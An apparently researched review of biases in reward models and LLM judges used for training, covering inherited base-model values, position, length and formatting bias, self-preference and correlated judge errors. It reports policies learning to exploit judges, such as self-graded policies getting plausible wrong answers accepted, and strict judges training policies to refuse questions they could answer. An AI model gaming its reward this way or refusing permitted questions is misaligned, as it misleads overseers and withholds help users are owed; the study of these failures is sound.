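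The clearest result is still a difference of degree. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups therefore had more communion words than agency words at the top. The comparison also mixes several influences. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and only five developers had produced all ten models. To show that the base model was responsible, the researchers had to examine the base models themselves.

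### The reward implied by two language models

The first test compared the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to each noun as the answer, using the 82 nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies. The same crossed pattern appeared. For the best thing, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. This held in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so the difference existed before anyone added a scoring layer or a preference label.

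They then compared the two models across the whole shared vocabulary. Solving the previous section's formula for the optimal policy, π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect which answer scores higher. The algebra holds for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if π was not trained from π₀. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, the log ratio of their probabilities is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues call this an implicit reward model.

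Used as it stands, the log ratio gives absurd results for rare tokens. Suppose Gemma gives a stray fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. The log ratio is 13.8. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the log ratio is only 1.6. The fragment would come out far ahead, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

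weighted score(y) = ½ × [p(y) + q(y)] × log[q(y)/p(y)]

Here p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the fragment about 0.000007. The weighted score measures which differences between the two models would be noticeable in what they write, and is no longer the reward in the derivation.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They then compared the copy with the original using eight candidate measures. The weighted score tied for best at ranking those ten words highest.

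For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairings all use the same question and models from the same two families, so they are not independent tests, but they make it unlikely that the difference in size between the public reward models explains the result.

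### How much the labels correct

The best evidence on how human labels affect an inherited bias comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the same small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and trained both with the same preference pairs and settings. The pairs came from either the Skywork collection or Unified Feedback, from which they drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive token search on it.

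In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first snapshot, narrowed over the next few, and then stopped narrowing for the rest of training. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "compromises" higher and "accuracy" lower. The training labels had partly corrected the models' opposite leanings, although nobody had collected them for that purpose.

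Training on more labels corrected more of the difference between Gemma and Llama. In the runs with Unified Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate that difference. The choice of data set had little effect.

That figure doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on a Qwen2.5 model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The Qwen-based model's gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

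The researchers also tested two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that had been trained on more than 630,000 pairs. A large gap remained. But the training objective included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved its leanings too. Training on 630,000 pairs without that term might still close the gap.

The training runs provide limited evidence about direct scoring for two reasons. The first snapshot came after 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, so even the widest gap was measured after training on 16,000 comparisons and doesn't show how far apart two prompted judges would be. All the runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning might remove more of what the reward model inherits from its base model.

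### Why ordinary preference labels say little about values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason why a preference for "love" or "freedom" survives training on tens of thousands of human choices. They followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training and asked them 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

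Most of the change in stance happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later training on two popular preference sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the stances much less. There were exceptions, such as climate change, where training against a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20.

Bhatia and colleagues found that in most preference pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in wording, tone or length. A comparison between two answers that both support immigration gives a reward model no information about whether to reward that support. Whatever the reward model inherited from its base model on that question can therefore remain unchanged after fitting.

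In one test, researchers had a model write 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a value and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs shifted the trained models' stances, most strongly towards positions they already tended to take. Reinforcement learning with a reward model barely shifted their stances at the standard setting, because the KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

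These experiments measured policies, not reward models, so they support the explanation only indirectly. If the explanation is right, the figure of 100,000 pairs reflects how rarely ordinary labels bear on agency and communion. A much smaller set that put the two directly against each other might close the gap, but it would help only with a difference somebody had already found.

### An earlier result on political bias

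*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) reported a bias in reward models that the training data didn't seem to explain, before anyone had traced a reward model's values to its base model. Three public reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The people who had supplied the preference labels seemed the obvious source, so the researchers trained new reward models using only pairs of true and false statements instead of preference labels.

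The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data, on four sets of facts. These were science facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and obvious facts written by other language models. They trained each of the 12 reward models five times on different splits of the data, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair as a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

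One of two explanations Fulay and colleagues tested was that the factual data contained political content. Using a keyword search and a manual check, they found such content in about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and they removed it before training the models.

The other possibility was that the reward models were responding to style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that saw only sequences of up to three words. On the obvious facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style is a good explanation there. On the other three sets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

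The results by topic don't fit well with another explanation, that the left-leaning statements were more often true. Reward models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labour unions, although facts can settle more of the debate on other topics. Their lean on climate change was not unusual, and they leaned right on taxation and the death penalty. The test statements might also be at fault, since GPT-3.5 may have written one side more persuasively than the other. The researchers audited the statements but still caution against relying too heavily on generated text.

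That leaves the base model as a plausible source, but the experiment can't confirm it because all 12 reward models came from one family, Pythia. Evidence about base models' politics is also mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which base models leaned right and fine-tuning moved them left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) instead found that base models' policy recommendations mostly leaned left, though less than those of finished assistants. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with German parties' positions and found the same increase in left-leaning bias with model size. That is consistent with a cause in the language models, but doesn't show which stage of training produces the bias.

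The size of the lean is uncertain too. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), more recent research confirms a leftward tendency but finds that earlier tests exaggerated it and that small changes in a question's format can shift the result substantially. Fulay and colleagues did not settle what caused their result. The later findings on Gemma and Llama show that a reward model can inherit values from its base model, but they concern different values and base models.

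### Longer answers

Nobody trains a policy to answer in one word, and a reward model's preference between "love" and "freedom" may be weak evidence of how it scores a page of advice. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues began to examine longer answers, using a search method that swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. The results resembled those for single tokens in several ways, but this was only a demonstration and did not test the difference between base models.

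*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the standard benchmark, provides evidence from complete answers. Reward models ranked answers written by their own base model, or by a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models also systematically favour or penalise text that resembles a particular language model's style. The fix that helped with length bias did not work well for this style bias. A reward model can therefore inherit a base model's stylistic preferences as well as its ranking of words, and the stylistic preferences may be harder to remove.

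Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in policies. They described social situations to models, such as a friend asking about a cake that deserved one star out of five, and asked what the speaker would say. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model with each combination of two preference sets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF gave more weight to kindness than those trained on UltraFeedback. But Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, both at the start and throughout training.

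Neither this study nor the one on agency and communion trained policies against reward models that differed only in their base model. Christian and colleagues expect the differences they found to carry over to the policy, since reinforcement learning favours the responses that score highest. That is reasonable, but how much would carry over is still unknown.

### Differences between models and distance from people

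Comparing base models can show that at least one of them has influenced the reward, but not which one is closer to what people value. If Gemma and Llama shared a bias, subtracting one's scores from the other's would hide it. Making them agree more wouldn't necessarily bring either closer to what people value, since both could converge on the labellers' faults.

Christian and colleagues (2025) compared the ten reward models' rankings with a ranking from a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. On average, two reward models put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.55), while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65 per cent (tau of 0.29). The visitors ranked "Universe" first, and the reward models ranked it around 320th on average.

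The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a differently worded question. Even so, the comparison suggests that reward models have a lot in common that they don't share with people. Similar pretraining and similar preference data may each explain some of this.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with representative US opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible survey answers into a probability distribution, then measured its distance from the answers of 60 groups of people. The overall distance depended mainly on the model. This result is hard to interpret because a model whose scores are close together will produce a nearly even distribution whatever its opinions are.

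The seven reward models were more consistent in which groups they were closest to, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, even though their base models included ones as different as DeBERTa and Pythia. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. This seems to conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, because two of their three public reward models, or close versions of them, were also in Elle's sample. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right. But a developer who ran only one test would get a very different idea of the model's politics depending on which one it was.

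### Whether a prompt can do the work of the labels

Direct scoring avoids the faults that human labels add, but also loses the correction they provide. In the training runs on Gemma and Llama, ordinary preference pairs brought two reward models closer together, although no one had known they differed. A developer who skips this training has to rely on the prompt and whatever correction the judge received in its earlier training.

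The evidence on prompts is mixed. Elle added descriptions of a social group to the input in three ways, for example by telling the reward model to answer as a member of that group. The effects were tiny, and most models came closer to the group's real opinions without the description. But these were trained reward models, mostly from 2023, and they may have had much less training than a judge model in following instructions to adopt someone's viewpoint.

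Prompts had much more effect on the commercial models that Murthy and colleagues tested. When prompted to be informative or to make the listener feel good, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all shifted in the expected direction, and further than people did when given the same goals. A prompt can therefore change the weight a model gives to a value, but the change may overshoot. The instruction to make the listener feel good produced a pattern that the researchers associate with sycophancy.

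Precise imitation seems to be the harder part. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers with those of a language model instructed to imitate each of them. Among other faults, the imitations stayed too close to the base model. They were also more inclined than the real participants to believe that people are fair and trustworthy. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) casts doubt on whether giving a model a persona captures the variety of views within a group, and suggests that fine-tuning may be more reliable.

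Labels can correct a bias that nobody has identified, as long as enough of the comparisons bear on it. Whoever writes a prompt, by contrast, has to know that the judge is biased, in which direction, and what the right balance is. An instruction to give equal weight to independence and to relationships might correct a judge that favours one of them, but nobody would think to write it without first measuring the difference. The judge must then interpret words such as "independence" and "equal weight" using the same base model that caused the bias.

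This advantage has limits. The labels did not narrow the Qwen-based model's gap, and they pull a reward model towards the tastes of whoever supplied them, including those described in the previous section. If a developer has already identified a bias, a clear prompt might well reduce it more than 100,000 general-purpose comparisons would, but none of these studies compared the two. A fair test would give judges built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen the same grading prompt, then compare the remaining gap between them with the gap between reward models trained from the same three base models.

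## What a model brings when it is asked for scores directly

Developers who score directly lose the correction that labels can provide, but they need no annotators or fitting step. Their scorer doesn't depend on old examples of the policy's writing, and they can change its standard by editing a few sentences.

### The case for direct scoring

Lee and colleagues use "staleness" to mean a reward model's loss of accuracy as the policy's answers drift away from the labelled answers in the reward model's training data. In their summarization experiments, the average summary grew from 132 characters before reinforcement learning to more than 160 after. A developer can fix staleness by repeatedly labelling new answers and training a new reward model, but that takes time.

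A pretrained model that scores answers directly isn't trained on the policy's early answers, so it can't become less accurate because later answers differ from them. But the policy can still produce text unlike anything in the model's own training data, and the model won't adapt to that text because its weights are fixed.

A written standard is also quick to change. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked the model for a score from 1 (useless and dishonest) to 10 (perfectly helpful and honest). A developer who also cares about brevity can add a sentence to the prompt and start a new run, whereas a reward model would need new labels.

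Models may be better at grading one answer than at choosing between two. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on both tasks, using summaries and helpful and harmless dialogue. The models' grades agreed with human preferences more often than their choices did in all 28 comparisons. The margin was tiny for a small Llama 3 model on summaries (61.2 per cent against 61.0) and large for Llama 3.1 405B on harmlessness (82 against 60). Most tests of judges' biases use pairs of answers, so they may overstate the bias in direct scoring.

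### What human raters preferred

The best-known evidence that direct scoring works in training comes from Lee and colleagues' human evaluations, though the models involved are now several generations old. Raters preferred the directly scored policy to the supervised model it started from 74 per cent of the time on summaries and 66 per cent on helpful dialogue. On summaries, they also preferred it 60 per cent of the time to a policy trained with a reward model, which had learned from labels produced by the same small PaLM 2 model that did the direct scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the labeller's judgement when it is fitted and becomes less accurate as the policy changes during training, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

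They also compared labels from the largest PaLM 2 model with human labels, using a trained reward model in both cases. Against the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on the model's labels won 50 per cent of the votes on summaries and 52 per cent on helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. In a third task, raters judged 88 per cent of its answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the other policy. The researchers did not test direct scoring on harmlessness, although these results are sometimes taken as support for it.

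They also did not compare direct scoring with human labels head to head. On summaries, the policy trained on human labels beat the supervised model 73 per cent of the time, and the policy trained with direct scoring beat it 74 per cent of the time, so the two may well be close. But two policies can beat a third equally often and still differ a lot from each other.

Winning votes also doesn't show that a scorer is unbiased. If the raters and the scorer both favour longer summaries, a policy that learns to write them will win more votes. Lee and colleagues estimated that with summaries of equal length, the 74 per cent would have been 65 and the 60 per cent would have been 56, though they admit that the correction is imperfect. The direct scorer may not have been very accurate either. When the same small model chose between pairs of summaries, it agreed with human labels only 63 per cent of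 the time, compared with 78 per cent for the largest model. It may have been better at grading than at choosing, but the policy's success is weak evidence about which mistakes the scorer made.

### Order of presentation

A model that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on the answers' content and so are less affected by their order. Size explains at most part of this bias, because recent judges of similar standing differ widely in how much of it they show.

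Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a common set of test conversations, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on these conversations, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model had a strong bias toward the second answer when it compared news summaries. Swapping the summaries changed its verdict 908 times. In 794 of those cases it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

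Asking the same question again won't expose the problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, although both had a large order bias. Swapping the answers does expose it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with judges from four families of open models, and 55.4 per cent of the verdicts reversed. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks answer A with probability q regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability

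q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than one half. A higher rate means that position is affecting the choice.

The usual correction for order bias is to average a judge's results over both orders, but how well this works depends on whether the developer averages probabilities or only counts wins. Suppose a judge slightly prefers answer A, by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and adds 1 for whichever answer comes first. It gives A a probability of 0.82 in first place and 0.38 in second. The average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 it would give without the order bias. If the developer records only the winners, each answer wins once and the result is a tie. Awuni and colleagues point out that treating reversals as ties removes the order bias but also discards any real preference in those pairs.

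Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem, since there is no second answer. But the prompt may list the possible scores with a description of each, and a judge can favour a score because of its place in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated a five-point list so that every score appeared equally often in every place. A judge with no order bias would choose each place 20 per cent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, and GPT-OSS-120B chose all five places about equally often.

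Changing the order of the list changed which answer ranked first for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. A uniform change in scores could not do this, and GRPO cancels only uniform changes, so the order matters for training. Xu and colleagues recommend averaging scores over a few random orders. This improved agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong bias. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging over ten. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used for summaries has no such list. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores.

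### Length and formatting

Longer answers usually contain more information, which may be why judges prefer them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work that separated an answer's general desirability from the amount of information in it and attributed most of long answers' advantage to the amount of information. It also cites a finding that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

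Whether current judges still have this bias depends on how one measures it. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and none of the 21 correlations reached 0.011. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper on correcting judges' biases (not the comparison of judges in rubric-based training with the same title), Soumik expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding anything of value. Llama 3.3 70B chose the long version 44 percentage points more often than the short one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short version 12 points more often.

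Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, so the choice of judges doesn't explain the disagreement. Ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in many other ways, which can hide a preference for padding that shows up when the content is the same. The controlled pairs are more relevant to training, where a policy can learn to pad its answers, but 50 pairs is a small sample.

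Formatting had a bigger effect than length. When Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 40 to 76 points. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two people chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to the human rate. Most of these judges therefore share the preference for lists that trained reward models learn from their labels, and the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in prompted evaluators.

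Evaluators usually correct for length statistically, by estimating how much it affects the verdicts and calculating what the win rate would be at equal length. This corrects comparisons between finished models, but by then the policy has already learned from the uncorrected rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective to keep answers at a similar length. For formatting, a developer could convert answers to plain text before grading, but this would also hide lists and tables that help the reader.

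### Familiar text

Many judges favour answers written by themselves or by related models. One proposed explanation is that a judge may prefer text it can easily predict. A model's own writing is usually the easiest for it to predict.

A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because some models simply write better answers. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, with no model judging its own. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers much more than the others, which made it seem heavily biased, but other judges also favoured Qwen's answers. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0 per cent of the support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 per cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference for Yi was also 7.6 points,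 although the Yi judge had looked almost unbiased because Yi's answers were less popular. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

The results fit the familiarity explanation. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When the researchers added token probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent but did not disappear. They describe this as a correlation.

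Familiarity would also explain why hiding the author's name does so little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

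*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no significant family preference in any of the three families it tested after using human scores to control for real differences in quality. Those judges scored answers against rubrics instead of choosing between them, which may have affected the result.

The obvious remedy for a judge's preference for familiar answers is to use a judge from another model family. GRPO also cancels any familiarity bonus that all of a policy's answers share, so only a preference for the most familiar answers within a group remains.

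The formula for the optimal policy shows what such a preference could do. Suppose the judge and the starting policy π₀ are the same model, and the reward is the answer's quality q(y) plus a small bonus for text the model finds likely:

r(y) = q(y) + a × log π₀(y)

Substituting this into π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z gives

π(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z

If a equals β, the exponent is 2. If two answers are equally good but one is three times as likely as the other before training, it becomes nine times as likely after training. The policy would become more predictable without getting better. The exact form of the bonus is a guess, because Awuni and colleagues measured likelihood per token in a different kind of test. They also did not train a policy.

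### Wording and grading scales

A written standard is easy to change, but even changes that shouldn't matter can alter the scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in number of points, use of fractions and use of negative numbers. Changing one of these features shifted the average score by about a tenth of the scale and moved roughly 20 per cent of texts to a different category (low, middle or high).

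Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to negative numbers. People have a similar difficulty with such scales. Zero on a scale from 0 to 10 suggests the absence of something, while −5 on a scale from −5 to 5 suggests its opposite, and toxicity has no clear opposite. A detailed rubric made no difference, so the problem is probably how the models turn a judgement into a number rather than vague criteria. More reasoning before the score did help the open models.

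*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from six models and 12 people on three scales. Agreement was highest on a 0-to-5 scale and lowest on a 0-to-10 scale, which is close to the 1-to-10 scale Lee and colleagues used. The models' own scores were least consistent across scales on open-ended tasks, where direct scoring is most useful. However, the measure of agreement also falls when a judge is uniformly harsh or lenient, a difference that GRPO would cancel out. The best scale for matching human scores may therefore not be the best for training.

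Wording has similar effects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges reworded versions of a safety policy that kept its meaning, and some verdicts changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive judge with one policy and the most sensitive with another, so a developer can't rely on one judge to be robust for every prompt. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on alternative scales, and it makes sense to repeat it with alternative wordings too. A developer who edits a prompt to make the judge stricter about safety would then know how much of the change in scores came from the stricter standard and how much from the rewording.

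### When the judge shares the policy's errors

Developers can reduce order bias by swapping the order of the answers, and reduce sensitivity to the rating scale by trying several scales. A mistake that the judge and the policy both make is harder to correct, because the judge is unlikely to mark it down.

Suppose a policy and a judge each get 20 per cent of multiple-choice questions wrong. Each question has three wrong options, and the judge accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. If their errors are independent, the judge is also wrong on 20 per cent of the questions the policy gets wrong, and on a third of those it picks the same wrong option, so it accepts about 7 per cent of the policy's wrong answers. If the two are copies of one model and always answer alike, the judge accepts every wrong answer. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of its accuracy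 would not reveal the difference.

Real models' errors partly overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture in a second set of 349 models. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to it. Developers create the same arrangement when they train a small model using scores from a larger one in the same family.

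In the most extreme case, the policy grades itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this using Qwen3 models with their reasoning suppressed, on school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent during training, while only 20 per cent were correct. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, its false-positive rate fell from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. So the model could often find the right answer but didn't use that ability when grading a plausible wrong one. This remedy suits mathematics better than advice or fiction, where there is no single correct answer.

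Self-grading doesn't always fail. Lee and colleagues' direct scoring won 66 per cent of votes in the dialogue experiment, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that, on four medical and scientific benchmarks, a small Qwen2.5 model learned nearly as much from its own judgements as from those of much larger judges. A policy can improve a good deal by learning to avoid the mistakes it can recognise, which raises its average score even if the mistakes it shares with the judge remain.

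In Yue and Vance's experiments, some judges taught policies to refuse questions about the capitals of former states, but a form of self-grading avoided most of this damage. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and otherwise rewarded "I don't know". On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. The policies refused only about 10 per cent of the questions about former states' capitals that they could answer before training, compared with more than 80 per cent under a strict judge. The method did worse for a Qwen model on one set of trivia questions, where the model was often confidently wrong and the majority vote rewarded its errors.

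Using several judges is a common way to guard against one judge's errors, but it works only to the extent that their errors differ. In Yue and Vance's study, when one of four judges from four developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges still led the two policies to refuse to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they could previously name.

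Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give a way to calculate how much a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

judges. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three of them worth 1.4. Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as closely correlated as errors by different Gemini models, so buying a judge from another company may add little independence.

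The correlation between frontier and smaller open models was only 0.07. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. But the smaller models make more mistakes. On general preference questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three frontier models alone. On safety questions, the mixed panel was right more often.

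High agreement between language models can also be misleading if the models disagree with people. For *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by the original articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human raters. Yet an older model trained on human labels for this task matched people's judgements better than any of the prompted models.

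Nobody has established why judges share so many errors. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models as judges with GRPO, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training is probably not the main reason. Adjusting for question difficulty, measured on smaller models, made little difference to the correlation between frontier models' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same errors in two different kinds of judge. It lists several possible causes, including an overly literal reading of the rubric, reluctance to give top marks and similar training, but its data can't distinguish between them.

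## Tracing a bias to its source

Finding out why judges share errors, or why a scorer favours lists or flattery, requires some record of how developers made these models. For a trained reward model, that record includes a set of labels that the developer can search, filter and retrain on. With direct scoring, the only record is of the judge's own development, and another company usually holds it.

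### The chain behind each score

A bias can enter anywhere between the pretraining text and the final score. Practice varies, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| Possible source | Trained reward model | Direct scoring | Usual state of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes, through the base model | Yes, through the judge | Private, except for fully open models |
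| Instruction data | Usually | Yes | Mostly private |
| Earlier preference training | Often | Usually | Mostly private |
| New preference labels | Yes | No | Public for many open reward models, private for commercial ones |
| Raters' backgrounds and reasons | Yes | Only through earlier training | Often missing altogether |
| Grading prompt | No | Yes | Known to the developer, sometimes public |
| Changes of model version | Rarely, since the developer keeps the weights | Yes, if another company hosts the judge | Known to the host, often not to the developer |

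Direct scoring makes a bias easier to trace in one respect, because it has fewer possible sources. With no new labels, a preference for lists must come from the prompt or the judge, and the developer can test the prompt in an afternoon by rewording it. If the preference persists, the next place to look is the judge's own training, which the developer usually can't inspect.

Even a careful trace of a trained reward model can stop at the same point. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between "freedom" and "love" back to the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, but they could not identify the text responsible because Meta and Google don't publish it. Companies tend to disclose only totals about their pretraining data. Termignon and colleagues, for example, cite Meta's report on Llama 2, which puts French at 0.16 per cent of the training text. That figure might help explain weak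 French, but it doesn't help trace a model's preference for "freedom" to its source.

Disclosure laws mostly require the same kind of summary. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California's AB 2013, which applies from January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their data sets. Neither law requires companies to release the data, so a developer who pays to use another company's model as a judge may learn what kinds of text it was trained on but can't search that text.

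### What a label set makes possible

The French service compar:IA, where visitors vote on pairs of answers, is an example of a documented label set. Its operators publish the conversations, the votes and visitors' reactions to individual messages as three data sets. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the votes and finds that the model gives higher scores to answers with numbered lists.

The easiest check is to take the pairs in which only one answer had a list and count how often that answer won, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with Skywork. If it won about half the time, the votes are an unlikely source of the bias. If it won far more often, the developer can remove the votes for lists in those pairs, train again and see whether the preference shrinks. Because a smaller data set may itself change the model, a fair comparison is a model trained with the same number of other votes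 removed at random. The terms of release allow answers from proprietary models, and some from open-weight models, to be used only for analysis and evaluation, so the developer may count features in all the data but may not train on all of it.

It would be more informative to know how much each vote contributed. Removing one vote at a time and training again would answer this exactly, but with 250,000 votes and an hour per run it would take 28 years on one machine. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Let b be a measure of the bias, such as the average amount by which the model scores a list above the same content in prose. Removing label i from a set of n labels changes b by approximately

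(1/n) × ∇b · H⁻¹ ∇loss(i)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it reflects how firmly the other labels hold the weights in place. For the Bradley-Terry loss,

∇loss(i) = −(1 − P) × ∇[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]

where P is the probability that the trained model gives to the rater's actual choice. If P is 0.99, the first factor is 0.01, and if P is 0.2, it is 0.8. Other things being equal, a vote that surprises the model therefore has 80 times the influence of one that it predicts confidently, so careless votes may rank high on the list.

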